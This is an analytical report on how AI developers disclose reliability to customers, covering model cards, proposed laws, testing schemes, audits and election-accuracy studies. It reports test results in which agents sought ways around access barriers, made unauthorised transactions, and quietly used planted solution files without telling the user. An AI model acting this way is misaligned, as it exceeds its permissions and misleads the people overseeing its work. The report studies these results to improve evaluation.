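A document for customers gives the marketing department more reason to get involved. Developers could choose easy tasks, report only improvements or describe a safeguard that doesn't work. In October, ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reported a watchdog group's finding that some of the product's child protections did not work as intended. Developers also write the current cards, so those have the same weakness, but a shop owner is less able than a specialist to spot a flattering test.

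Standard templates would help because a developer couldn't drop a heading unnoticed. The developers whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed liked the idea but wanted any template to be practical. The template would also have to specify the tasks and how to count an error, or each company could still choose its own tasks and definitions. Companies might try to influence those rules. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have pushed US states for wording that would exempt some of their key products. One person interviewed for the EvalEval study wanted outside technical experts to help write the rules, to keep companies from controlling them.

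Developers also have a legal reason to stay quiet, because a customer's lawyer could quote a published fault in court. Reuel and colleagues therefore suggest safe harbours, legal rules that would protect developers who report problems in good faith. If this protection covered the harm itself, a developer could list a fault and then refuse to compensate anyone it harmed. A narrower rule could prevent penalties for the admission but still let customers recover their losses.

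### The consumer groups' bill

The most detailed proposal from consumer groups is a model law. Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026), in *People-First Chatbot Bill*, wrote it for the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the children's group Fairplay. Chatbot providers would have to assess the risk of three things:

- death, attempted suicide or a psychiatric emergency
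- emotional dependence
- compulsive use

Companies would publish information about the assessment at least every three months, using measures chosen by a state's attorney general. A single official, rather than each company, would decide what counts as evidence.

The bill also sets rules beyond disclosure. Providers would need an adult's consent to train on what that person typed, could not train on minors' input, and could generally keep chat logs for no more than five years. They would be liable for injuries their chatbots caused users even if they had taken all reasonable care. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) instead proposes a duty of care, which would normally make a company's liability depend on whether it had acted reasonably. Under either rule, the entry for "who answers for harm" could include the company's legal liability as well as the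 developer's own terms.

According to the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Celebrates House Introduction of the People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), legislators in seven states had introduced the model bill by July, when two Democrats introduced a federal version. But the model bill does not require disclosure of error rates, so it does not address the most common complaint in the surveys of Claude users and British small firms.

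The bill could also burden the people it is meant to help. Winters and colleagues define a provider as anyone "creating, distributing, or otherwise making available a chatbot", with no minimum size, so a shop that puts a chatbot on its website appears to qualify. The owner might have to publish risk assessments every three months and pay for injuries caused by a model someone else trained. The South Carolina Small Business Chamber of Commerce has nevertheless endorsed the bill.

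Testing is expensive for small developers as well. Weidinger and colleagues report that running HELM, a broad set of tests from Stanford, once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 for access to the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones. Reuel and colleagues warn that new reporting duties could fall hardest on small developers and on organisations in poorer countries. A fair rule could require every developer to complete the entries that need only its existing records, such as data handling, known failures and its own terms, and require larger companies to measure error rates as well. California's SB 53 already divides developers by revenue.

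### Adding, reordering and blocking releases

"Rebuilding" could mean that a developer adds chapters to its current card, reorders the existing results, or refuses to release a model that fails its users too often.

Adding a chapter on everyday errors would be expensive, because someone has to build the tests and check the answers. It might also change what developers do. Weidinger and colleagues say the original model card template made it more common to report results separately for different groups of people, since developers had to run those tests to fill in the form. But a chapter on page 190 would do little for the shop owner, who may not read that far.

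Reordering takes much less work, because the developer has already run the tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a working version of this idea, an online tool that shows the same test records in two ways. The default view summarizes in plain language what a test measures, its main weakness and whom it is for. The research view shows the technical settings and lists any that are missing. In the summary, those gaps appear as a note that nobody has documented how the tester prompted the model.

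The designers interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, but no ordinary users, so they don't yet know whether a shop owner could use the summary. There is also little information to reorganize. The tool covers 5,816 models, and 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a test, only one party had reported a result, so readers have nothing to compare it against.

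Changing what blocks a release would have the largest effect and meet the most resistance. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* argues that disclosing safeguards works only if the developer can't release the model without those safeguards. This is convincing for abuse images, because the victims never read the model card and couldn't protect themselves if they did, but it is too strong for wrong answers. A business owner who learns that a chatbot often misquotes refund rules can check those replies or buy a different product, even if the problem didn't block the model's release.

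The comparison with cars supports rules on releasing AI systems more than it supports better disclosure documents, because better documents for buyers would not have forced manufacturers to fit safer brakes. Weidinger and colleagues cite an official estimate that vehicle safety work in the United States saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. They trace this progress to a 1966 safety law and quote the campaigner Ralph Nader, who gave much of the credit to mandatory standards, active monitoring and recalls.

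A release rule for errors would work better if it compared the new model with its predecessor on each common task, instead of copying the rule for weapons. Holding back a model that could help make a weapon spares the public that risk, but when a developer withholds a model because it makes mistakes, customers keep using the old one, which may make more. If Astra had narrowly failed a fixed accuracy limit, ChatGPT users would have been left with the less accurate Sol. Under a comparative rule, a developer could release a model that did worse on refunds but better on everything else, keep the old model available for refund questions and tell deployers why.

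## The case for separate documents from separate bodies

A biologist who wants to judge whether Fable 5.1 could help someone make a weapon needs the test scenarios, the scoring rules and the results for the version without safety training. A shopkeeper who wants to connect Fable to an order database needs perhaps two pages on wrong answers, customer records and liability. People who favour separate documents think a single document will always be too vague for the biologist and too long for the shopkeeper. They would keep the technical report for specialists and give customers a separate document, often by a different author.

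One reason to have a separate body write the customer document is that no single company knows everything a customer needs. Anthropic knows how long it keeps data, but only the firm that sells a shop its chatbot knows the system prompt and which records the model can read. Neither company is the natural choice to grade its own product. Another reason for separate documents is that a developer has good grounds for withholding parts of a weapons report, whereas a customer document is useless unless customers can read it.

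Nobody has built the whole arrangement. Small-business lobbyists, Singapore's government, standards bodies and AI auditors have each built or proposed a piece of it.

### Dossiers and leaflets

Medicines are already documented roughly this way. In the European Union, a company that wants to sell a medicine sends the regulator a dossier on its manufacture, laboratory studies and clinical trials. The regulator also approves a short summary for doctors and pharmacists, and a leaflet for the box. The leaflet covers what the medicine is for, who shouldn't take it, how to take it and its possible side effects. EU law requires the leaflet to agree with the summary, and the company has to consult patients on whether it is clear and easy to use.

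Most patients never see the dossier, so they depend on the agreement rule. Without it, a company could report a side effect to the regulator and leave it off the leaflet. A similar rule for AI could require the customer document to warn buyers about faults such as Fable's tendency to guess passwords, and a body that had read both documents would check that it did. California's SB 53 doesn't require this, because its ban on false statements doesn't cover ordinary faults.

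The comparison with medicines supports separate documents more than separate authors, because the drug company writes both the dossier and the leaflet, and the regulator checks them. Unlike a tablet, which is the same in every pharmacy, a chatbot changes with its prompt and database. Anthropic could write a leaflet describing Fable, but the firm that sells the chatbot would have to write another one for its own product.

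### The federation's model card

The nearest thing to a customer leaflet in current policy debate is a 2026 proposal from the Federation of Small Businesses. The federation wants the UK government to make AI providers publish standard "model cards". According to Caterer Licensee, a business could use the card to find out:

- what happens to its data
- where the provider stores the data
- whether the provider uses the data to train models
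- who owns the output
- who is responsible when things go wrong

This card has little in common with the one Mitchell and colleagues proposed except the name, because nobody has to test a model to fill it in. Providers could complete the first three entries from their existing policies. The federation accepts that some already publish the answers, though not always in a consistent or accessible format.

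Ownership and responsibility are harder to settle. Paul Wilson, the federation's policy director, told MPs about a fashion business that considered using AI to design T-shirts and then backed away. He said the owner couldn't tell whether a design would belong to the client who wrote the prompt, the AI provider or the business. His evidence appears in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). A provider can repeat its terms in a card, but it can't use the card to settle a question that the law leaves open. The federation separately asks for rules on who is liable for an AI tool's mistakes.

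The list has no entry for error rates, even though wrong answers were the most common worry in the federation's own survey. Wilson told the Business and Trade Committee that AI users believe more strongly than non-users that models give inaccurate responses. Neither of his two proposals would give a shopkeeper an error rate to compare. He suggested that the government regulate large models and create a "responsible AI essentials" scheme, similar to the UK's Cyber Essentials security certificate, to help firms set limits on their own use of AI.

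The cards would be kept in one place, so that thousands of firms wouldn't each have to investigate the same few suppliers. *AI Essentials* (2026), a commentary on the federation's full report by the security company CyberSmart, suggests adding entries on how long the provider keeps data, how it notifies customers of incidents and what changes in each new model. Asian Trader's *FSB urges AI minister to help small firms adopt technology with confidence* (2026) reports that the federation repeated its request after the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gained a seat in the Cabinet. The cards were still only a proposal at that point.

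### Singapore's tests of finished applications

Singapore has gone further on wrong answers. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is a voluntary guide to testing finished products built on language models. It covers five risks: inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and prompts that attack the application. Inaccurate answers include mistakes about a company's own policies, which is what the shop owner fears.

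The tester first chooses the risks that matter for the application and sets a passing score for each. The tester then tries the complete application from the outside, as a customer would use it. If the results are poor, the tester examines individual parts, such as the filters or the step that looks up documents. For the shop's chatbot, the tester might write questions about returns with known answers, add some questions that the chatbot shouldn't attempt, and try to extract another customer's address. IMDA also recommends checking for excessive caution, because a chatbot that refused to discuss any order would never leak an address but would be no use to the shop.

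The guide sets no universal pass mark, because a medical diagnosis tool has to be more accurate than a general enquiry chatbot. That is sensible, but a shopkeeper comparing two chatbots may find that their makers chose different tests and different pass marks. IMDA lists making results comparable as future work.

The guide draws on a 2025 pilot by IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit that IMDA set up. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes how the pilot matched 17 organisations that used AI applications with 16 testing firms. Accuracy was among the three risks that interested most of the organisations. The testers mostly wrote new questions for each application and rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check for harmful content in applications that outsiders would use. If specialists found general benchmarks unsuitable for judging a particular product,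 a shop owner is unlikely to learn much about a chatbot's accuracy from the benchmark scores in a system card.

The pilot became a permanent "sandbox", in which companies and testers agree terms between themselves and publish a case study. It offers limited funding and no regulatory approval. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* counts 30 applications from 14 sectors since February 2025. That is a small number, and companies with poor products have little reason to volunteer. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes an earlier exercise with IMDA, in which the testing firm examined Singapore Airlines' search assistant.

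Singapore also wants to vet the firms that test AI systems. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reports that the foundation wants this because businesses have trouble finding capable firms without a clear definition of a qualified one. Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, to make tests of generative AI easier to repeat and compare, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*.

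### Grades and ratings

AILuminate comes closer to a grade that shoppers might recognise. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version of this benchmark, which the nonprofit MLCommons developed with the AI Verify Foundation and contributors from companies including Google, Meta and Nvidia. It tests chatbots with prompts in 12 hazard categories, among them violent crime, weapons, self-harm, defamation, privacy, and advice on health, money, law and elections. A group of specially trained AI models judges the replies, and people check a small percentage. MLCommons publishes 12,000 practice prompts per language and keeps another 12,000 private for the official test, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass.

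Most grades depend on a comparison with a reference system. Suppose the reference system gives unacceptable replies to 240 of the private prompts, or 2%.

| Grade | Rule | Unacceptable replies in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of all replies | Fewer than 12 |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference system's number | Fewer than 120 |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times that number | 120 to 360 |
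| Fair | More than one and a half times that number | More than 360 |
| Poor | More than three times that number | More than 720 |

AILuminate measures how well a chatbot resists prompts that try to draw out harmful content, though MLCommons calls it a "risk and reliability" benchmark. A chatbot graded Very Good may still invent a returns policy. The benchmark also tests only one prompt and reply at a time, so it can't detect the gradual dependence that Ibrahim and colleagues describe.

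Uptake is much wider than in Singapore's sandbox. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* gives a total of 109 models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models earned Good or Very Good under normal conditions, but every model did worse when testers tried to jailbreak it. MLCommons' *AILuminate Global Assurance* (2026) announced a testing service for developers and an AILuminate Risk Label.

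Other ratings come from groups that have no part in building the models. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews films and apps for parents, also rates AI products. In 2025 it judged AI companions such as Character.AI an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18. A parent can act on that verdict without reading any test results. But Common Sense Media rates only the products it chooses to review, and a small business would need a different kind of rating.

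The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies instead of products. Anthropic came first, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including current harms. They relied on public documents and the companies' survey answers, so if a developer publishes little about everyday errors, the graders have little evidence about them.

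### Certificates for organisations and agents

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its use or development of AI. A certifier checks that the organisation has a working system for this and keeps improving it. BSI (2025), the British standards body, announced in November that it was the first certifier with UK accreditation for the standard. A certificate is some evidence that a chatbot company has procedures for handling errors, but it doesn't show how many errors remain. CyberSmart considers the standard more than many small users of AI need at first.

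The UK government tried to make something simpler. *AI Management Essentials tool government response*, from the UK's technology department, DSIT, describes a self-assessment for organisations of any size, including start-ups. CyberSmart reports that people who responded to the consultation wanted plainer language and more practical guidance, and that the government decided not to publish the tool in its proposed form.

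AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents from the AI Underwriting Company, which also arranges insurance for them. Its headings include data and privacy, reliability, and accountability, so it covers all three of the shop owner's concerns. It combines checks on a company's policies with technical tests of the agent. The firm selling the chatbot would seek the certificate, and the shop could ask for it before signing a contract.

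| Scheme | What it covers | Who runs it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation's model card | Data, ownership and responsibility | AI providers, if the government requires it | Providers |
| Singapore's sandbox | One finished application | IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, with private firms doing the testing | Terms vary, with limited public funding |
| AILuminate | Harmful replies in 12 categories | MLCommons | A nonprofit, with help from volunteers |
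| Common Sense Media's ratings | Products that children may use | Common Sense Media | A nonprofit |
| ISO 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | Certifiers such as BSI | The organisation seeking the certificate |

### Assessors inside the developers

Some of what customers want to know is visible only from inside the developer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors verify developers' safety and security claims using confidential information, including training records and interviews with staff. Their scope is far wider than catastrophe, with four kinds of risk:

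- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, including errors that harm a user because the system is unreliable
- theft of models or of users' data
- social effects, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm

They would also separate the documents by reader, with the full report going to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version going to everyone else. This resembles the system for medicines, except that the auditor would write both documents.

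Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, from the lowest, where auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, to the highest, where they could rule out serious deception by the company. The best current practice matches the lowest level, and the top two aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible. Several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have experience of this work and may benefit if more of it is done.

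Two developers have since given outside evaluators more access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

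These groups specialise in subjects like dangerous capabilities, deception and what happens inside a model. Their work may reveal that a model falsely reports finishing tasks, which matters to customers. But a shop owner can't count on them to test a model's answers about refunds or check when Anthropic deletes customer records. So far, the assessors with the deepest access mainly serve specialist readers.

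Outside assessments need context too. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template that records who the assessors were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The template also includes an executive summary that readers without technical training can follow. A developer could add this information to its system card instead of publishing another document.

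They then scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully each covered these points, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.25 for what the assessors tested, but only 0.35 for their access and resources and 0.15 for how they were selected and paid. The scores measure the reporting, not the quality of the tests. Most of the reports came from developers testing their own models, where it's fairly obvious who paid. But all seven reports from Apollo Research, METR and AISI also scored zero on selection and payment, so publishing a report through a separate body doesn't guarantee that readers can judge that body's independence.

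### What outsiders cannot see

Outside testers can't see what a developer stores or deletes, and businesses that build on someone else's model have a similar problem. One entry in KPMG's *AI system cards* (2026), which documents how an organisation uses AI, records that nobody could test data integrity because the model's data sets were unavailable.

Supporters of separate documents can answer that outsiders don't need to write every document. The federation's card would come from the provider, which knows its own storage rules, and the government would only require the provider to publish them. Auditors with inside access could then compare the card with the company's records. This is a good answer for facts the provider already knows, but it changes the proposal, because for data handling the separate body would be checking a document that the developer wrote, as a medicines regulator does.

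### Certificates and changing models

Brundage and colleagues warn that an assessment's correct findings may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers adjust their models and the software around them. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* similarly says that assessments by the firms it plans to accredit won't cover later changes to the tested systems. A chatbot company could switch to a new model the day after its test and keep displaying the result.

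One reply is to attach conditions to each result. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically once the main assumptions behind them stop being true, with automated monitoring between full assessments. Staufer and colleagues want assessors to state in advance what would make a report obsolete, such as substantial retraining. IMDA advises companies to repeat the original tests when they change the model, the system prompt or the connected software, and to run a smaller set at regular intervals. A new returns policy would also require new test questions. All of this depends on somebody knowing about the change, so the developer would need to tell the chatbot firm, and the chatbot firm would need to tell the shop.

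Another reply is to certify something that changes more slowly. CyberSmart suggests certifying a firm's process for approving and controlling AI tools, so that the firm doesn't need a new certificate for every product. Such a certificate can stay valid for longer because it contains little about any one model. A shop could use it to show customers that it takes care, but not to choose between two chatbots.

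### Who pays the tester

If a company chooses and pays its tester, the tester has a reason to be lenient. In Singapore's sandbox, companies pick a testing partner through commercial discussions. This arrangement suits a company looking for faults to fix, but it gives customers less reason to trust the published result.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies shopping for a friendly auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also suggest a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation from auditing firms that do poor work. They call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they assess.

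Some testers avoid the problem by taking no money from the companies. Consumer Reports buys the products it tests and relies largely on its members and donors. METR has in the past declined payment for its evaluations, though it accepted free model access and computing credits. A nonprofit may still have ties that readers should know about. Common Sense Media announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2024 to produce AI guidelines and educational material for families.

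Drug companies in the United States also pay fees to the agency that assesses them, the Food and Drug Administration, but they can't take their application to a more lenient one. Paying the assessor may therefore matter less than being free to choose it. Assigning testers to chatbot companies, instead of letting each company choose, would remove much of the conflict even if the companies still paid.

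### Small deployers

A shop with four employees can't run Singapore's full set of tests. Projects in the sandbox take up to three months, and no organisation in the pilot had suitable test questions ready to use. One tester complained of "too much headache over the cost and complexity" of testing and wanted easier access for small firms. Small firms face a similar problem with certificates. Only 3% of small British businesses held Cyber Essentials in 2025, and CyberSmart reports that cost and time contributed to the low take-up. If large customers began to demand an AI certificate, some small suppliers could lose work even though they used AI safely.

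Free software helps a little. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains how to connect an application, choose a test, such as one for data disclosure, and receive a grade from A to E. The example uses an OpenAI model as the judge, so the tester also needs an OpenAI account. Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS, a sandbox participant, found tests easy to run but hard to choose and interpret. The grade doesn't solve that problem for an owner who picked the wrong test.

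A shop that uses a chatbot shouldn't have to do most of the testing itself. The firm that sells the chatbot could test it once for hundreds of shops, using a typical returns policy and invented customer records, and publish the results with the version of the model and the prompt it used. Each shop would then have to check only what is particular to it. The owner could put 50 questions from last month's emails to the chatbot and compare the answers with the shop's policy. This would probably reveal a common mistake, such as quoting the wrong deadline for returns, but could easily miss a rare one.

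## Whether everyday reliability can be measured before release

If the shop's chatbot answers all 50 of the owner's test questions correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 6%, because a chatbot with that error rate has about a 5% chance of answering 50 questions without a mistake. A developer can ask a model 5,000 questions and estimate its error rate much more precisely, but none of those questions will be about this shop's returns policy. If the developer's rate is a poor guide to the shop's, a disclosure rebuilt around error rates would be of little use to the owner.

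### How a test of factual accuracy works

The tester asks the model questions with known answers and checks each reply against them. A reply can be right, wrong or "I don't know". For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used the public part of AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that covers 41 topics. The model had to answer without web search or a database.

The net score is the share of questions answered right minus the share answered wrong, with declined questions counting as zero. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57. A model could get that score by answering 78.5% of questions right and 21.5% wrong, or by answering 57% right and declining the rest. Based on the net score alone, Mythos 5.1 could have answered anywhere from 0% to 21.5% of the questions wrong.

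Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and that this contributed to its higher rates of both right and wrong answers. An invented example with 100 questions shows how both rates can rise together.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 62 | 8 | 30 | 0.54 |
| Bold | 67 | 13 | 20 | 0.54 |

The bold model answered ten questions that the cautious one declined, and got half of them right. Its net score was the same, but it gave over 60% more wrong answers. Anthropic's result follows a similar pattern. Mythos 5.1's net score was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, a difference within the margin of error.

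Whether a model should guess when it is unsure depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses *k* points, and the model has a probability *p* of being right. Guessing raises the expected score when *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). AA-Omniscience sets *k* at 1, so guessing is worthwhile whenever the model is more likely to be right than wrong. Someone asking about a tax rule might lose nine times as much from a wrong answer as they would gain from a right one, and would want the model to decline unless it was at least 90% likely to be right.

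A model's rank can also depend on the measure. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on AA-Omniscience for factual recall but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it could have admitted ignorance. On the second measure, the cautious model in the invented example answered wrongly on 8 of the 38 questions it didn't get right (21%), and the bold one on 13 of 33 (39%). A developer could truthfully advertise the first-place rank and omit the other, so a useful disclosure would give the shares of right, wrong and declined answers together.

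Medical scores are even harder to turn into an error rate, and a patient can't read them as the chance that a particular piece of advice is right. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, a test for clinicians' uses of AI, compared with 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test awards points for meeting a list of criteria, which favours long answers, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's replies averaged 3,185 characters, so the deduction lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. On other versions of HealthBench, Astra's scores ranged from 36.6 to 95.5.

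### Why a test score isn't a user's error rate

Developers often choose hard questions because easy ones no longer show differences between models. OpenAI built its main safety tests from real conversations that its earlier models had handled badly, and warns that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic".

Suppose a test consists of the hardest 1% of the questions users ask, and a model fails 30% of them. If it also fails 1% of ordinary questions, its overall failure rate is about 1.3%. If it fails only 0.1% of ordinary questions, the overall rate is about 0.4%. The test result is the same in both cases, so a reader can't work out the overall rate without knowing how often the model fails ordinary questions and how common the hard ones are.

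Tests and products also differ in the tools they give a model. AA-Omniscience measures how well a model recalls facts, but a shop's chatbot looks up the returns policy in a document. The chatbot could answer well even if its model recalls facts poorly, or answer badly with an excellent model if it retrieves last year's policy.

Customers may not get the model that the developer tested. Anthropic ran its accuracy tests on Mythos 5.1, whereas Fable 5.1's filters sometimes redirect requests to an older model. Anthropic repeated its behavioural audit with the filters on, in about 720 sessions, and found that redirecting requests made behaviour slightly worse on several measures. Results also depend on settings. OpenAI found that Astra's factual accuracy improved most when the model answered quickly with little reasoning, so customers who already used slower settings may notice less of a change.

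Instructions can matter more than any of this. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of relevant runs without the confirmation policy and 7.4% with it. The policy made much less difference to Astra. A deployer that wrote its own instructions for an agent built on Sol might therefore have had five times the error rate that OpenAI measured for its own product, or might have done well with better instructions.

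### Errors over many steps

An agent that handles a refund might read an email, find the order, check the policy, calculate the amount, send the money and update the records. If every step has to go right and the steps are independent, the chance of finishing the job is the product of the steps' success rates. With 20 steps that each succeed 99% of the time, that chance is about 82% (0.99²⁰).

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
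|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |

To finish 95% of 20-step jobs, an agent would need to get about 99.7% of its steps right. Small differences between models on single questions can therefore become large differences on long jobs.

The steps in a real job are rarely independent, though. In 100 jobs of 20 steps each, an agent with a 1% error rate makes about 20 mistakes. If those mistakes are scattered at random, they spoil about 18 jobs. If they all happen in one job, perhaps because the agent can't read one supplier's invoices, the other 99 jobs finish correctly. The owner could then send that supplier's invoices to an employee and trust the agent with the rest.

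The calculation also assumes the agent never corrects its mistakes. Noticing and correcting half of them would raise its effective success rate per step from 99% to 99.5%, and its success rate over 20 steps from 82% to about 90%. The calculation treats all failures as equally serious, too. An agent that opens the wrong customer's record at step 3 may carry out the remaining 17 steps on the wrong account, while a mistake at step 20 may only misspell a name in a receipt.

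Repeating the same job helps to show whether failures are predictable. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) had simulated customers ask an agent to change or return orders under a shop's written policy. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but fewer than a quarter of them on all eight attempts. That second figure would have been about 2% if every attempt had an independent 61% chance of success, and 61% if the agent always passed or always failed a given task. GPT-4o is much less capable than current models, but the method suits any agent that will do the same job hundreds of times.

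A completion rate also doesn't show how the agent completed the task. OpenAI tested how an agent in a simulated workplace responded to barriers, such as a message denying it access. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off controls that might have stopped the agent. Anthropic gave Claude coding tasks whose files already contained the solution, and Mythos 5.1 used it without telling the user 70.1% of the time. A test that counted only finished tasks could have marked many of these runs as successes.

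### Chatbots and the 2026 elections

The American midterms of November 2026 gave outsiders a good chance to test chatbots on questions people were asking. Questions about voting rules have official answers, and a wrong answer can cause someone to lose their vote. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a study that Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned from the firm Dewey Digital. The researchers took questions from Google's most common search suggestions and put them word for word to seven AI services. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 closely contested races.

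In an October sample of questions on how to vote, 13.9% of the answers were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The researchers judged that fewer than half of those errors, or 5.9% of all answers, could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or skipping a required step. Claude was wrong or outdated in about one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. Questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error message or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. An accuracy test that rewarded declining to answer would have counted many of those refusals as harmless, even though they left voters without help.

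Earlier in 2026, Anthropic prepared for the US midterms by testing whether more than 200 questions about them, each in three versions, triggered a web search. This was a sensible test, since a model can't know about events after its training data ends, but a chatbot can search and still give a wrong answer. In October, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides that the Washington Post had requested from six chatbots for addresses in every US county. The chatbots failed to identify the address's congressional district 48% of the time, and ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that didn't exist. The errors often came from websites that had apparently used AI to produce their pages.

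A developer would struggle to catch such errors before release, because some of the websites may not have existed then. The right answers also change, so an answer key from the spring could be wrong by November. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that registration deadlines, postal voting rules and candidates differ between places and change with every election.

Other tests have produced higher figures. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study, published in May, in which the startup Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers on elections had at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI graded the answers with its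 own AI model, which experts had helped build. The 90% figure depends heavily on how that model grades bias and sourcing, so the 36% figure is the better guide to wrong answers.

In Scotland, the think tank Demos found misinformation in response to 34% of its questions about three real constituencies, including false claims that voters needed identification at polling stations. Anchor Change, a newsletter that relays the finding, suggests that AI companies hadn't given the Scottish election much priority. If so, a national average could look good while voters in smaller places got much worse answers.

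The broadest test of news answers is reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems.

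| Test | Services tested | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good, October 2026 | 7 | How to vote | 13.9% wrong or outdated; 5.9% could mislead a voter |
| Washington Post, October 2026 | 6 | Voter guides for addresses in every county | Congressional district missing in 48% |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | 4 | Elections | Nearly 36% with a factual error |
| Demos, Scotland | Number not given | Three constituencies | Misinformation in response to 34% of questions |
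| European broadcasters, 2025 | 4 | News | 45% with a significant problem; 20% with a major accuracy problem |

These figures can't be averaged into an error rate for chatbots, because a voter guide with dozens of facts has many more chances for a mistake than a reply about one deadline, and missing information is a different failure from false information. But each result describes performance on a task readers recognise, which AA-Omniscience's 0.57 does not. A voter who knew the October figures could reasonably check any deadline with an election office.

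### The same answer for different people

An error rate also counts a bad answer as equally bad for everyone who gets it. *Safe for Whom?*, a study by Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, tested that assumption. In its example, a user asks about getting in shape for a big event, and a typical reply recommends eating a little less and losing one or two pounds a week. A fact-checker might find nothing wrong with that advice, and it suits a healthy 27-year-old runner, but it could endanger a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

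The researchers collected 2,700 Reddit posts on health and money. They used AI models to find the posts that asked for advice and turn them into general questions. They then chose six questions on each of eight themes, such as debt and home ownership. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as a low income, few friends and a chronic illness.

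GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without seeing the profiles. OpenAI's o3 then rated each reply's safety from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). It rated every reply for a generic user and again for users with particular profiles. The table gives the range of average ratings across the three models.

| What the rater knew about the user | Health advice | Financial advice |
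|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0–5.1 | 4.6–5.0 |
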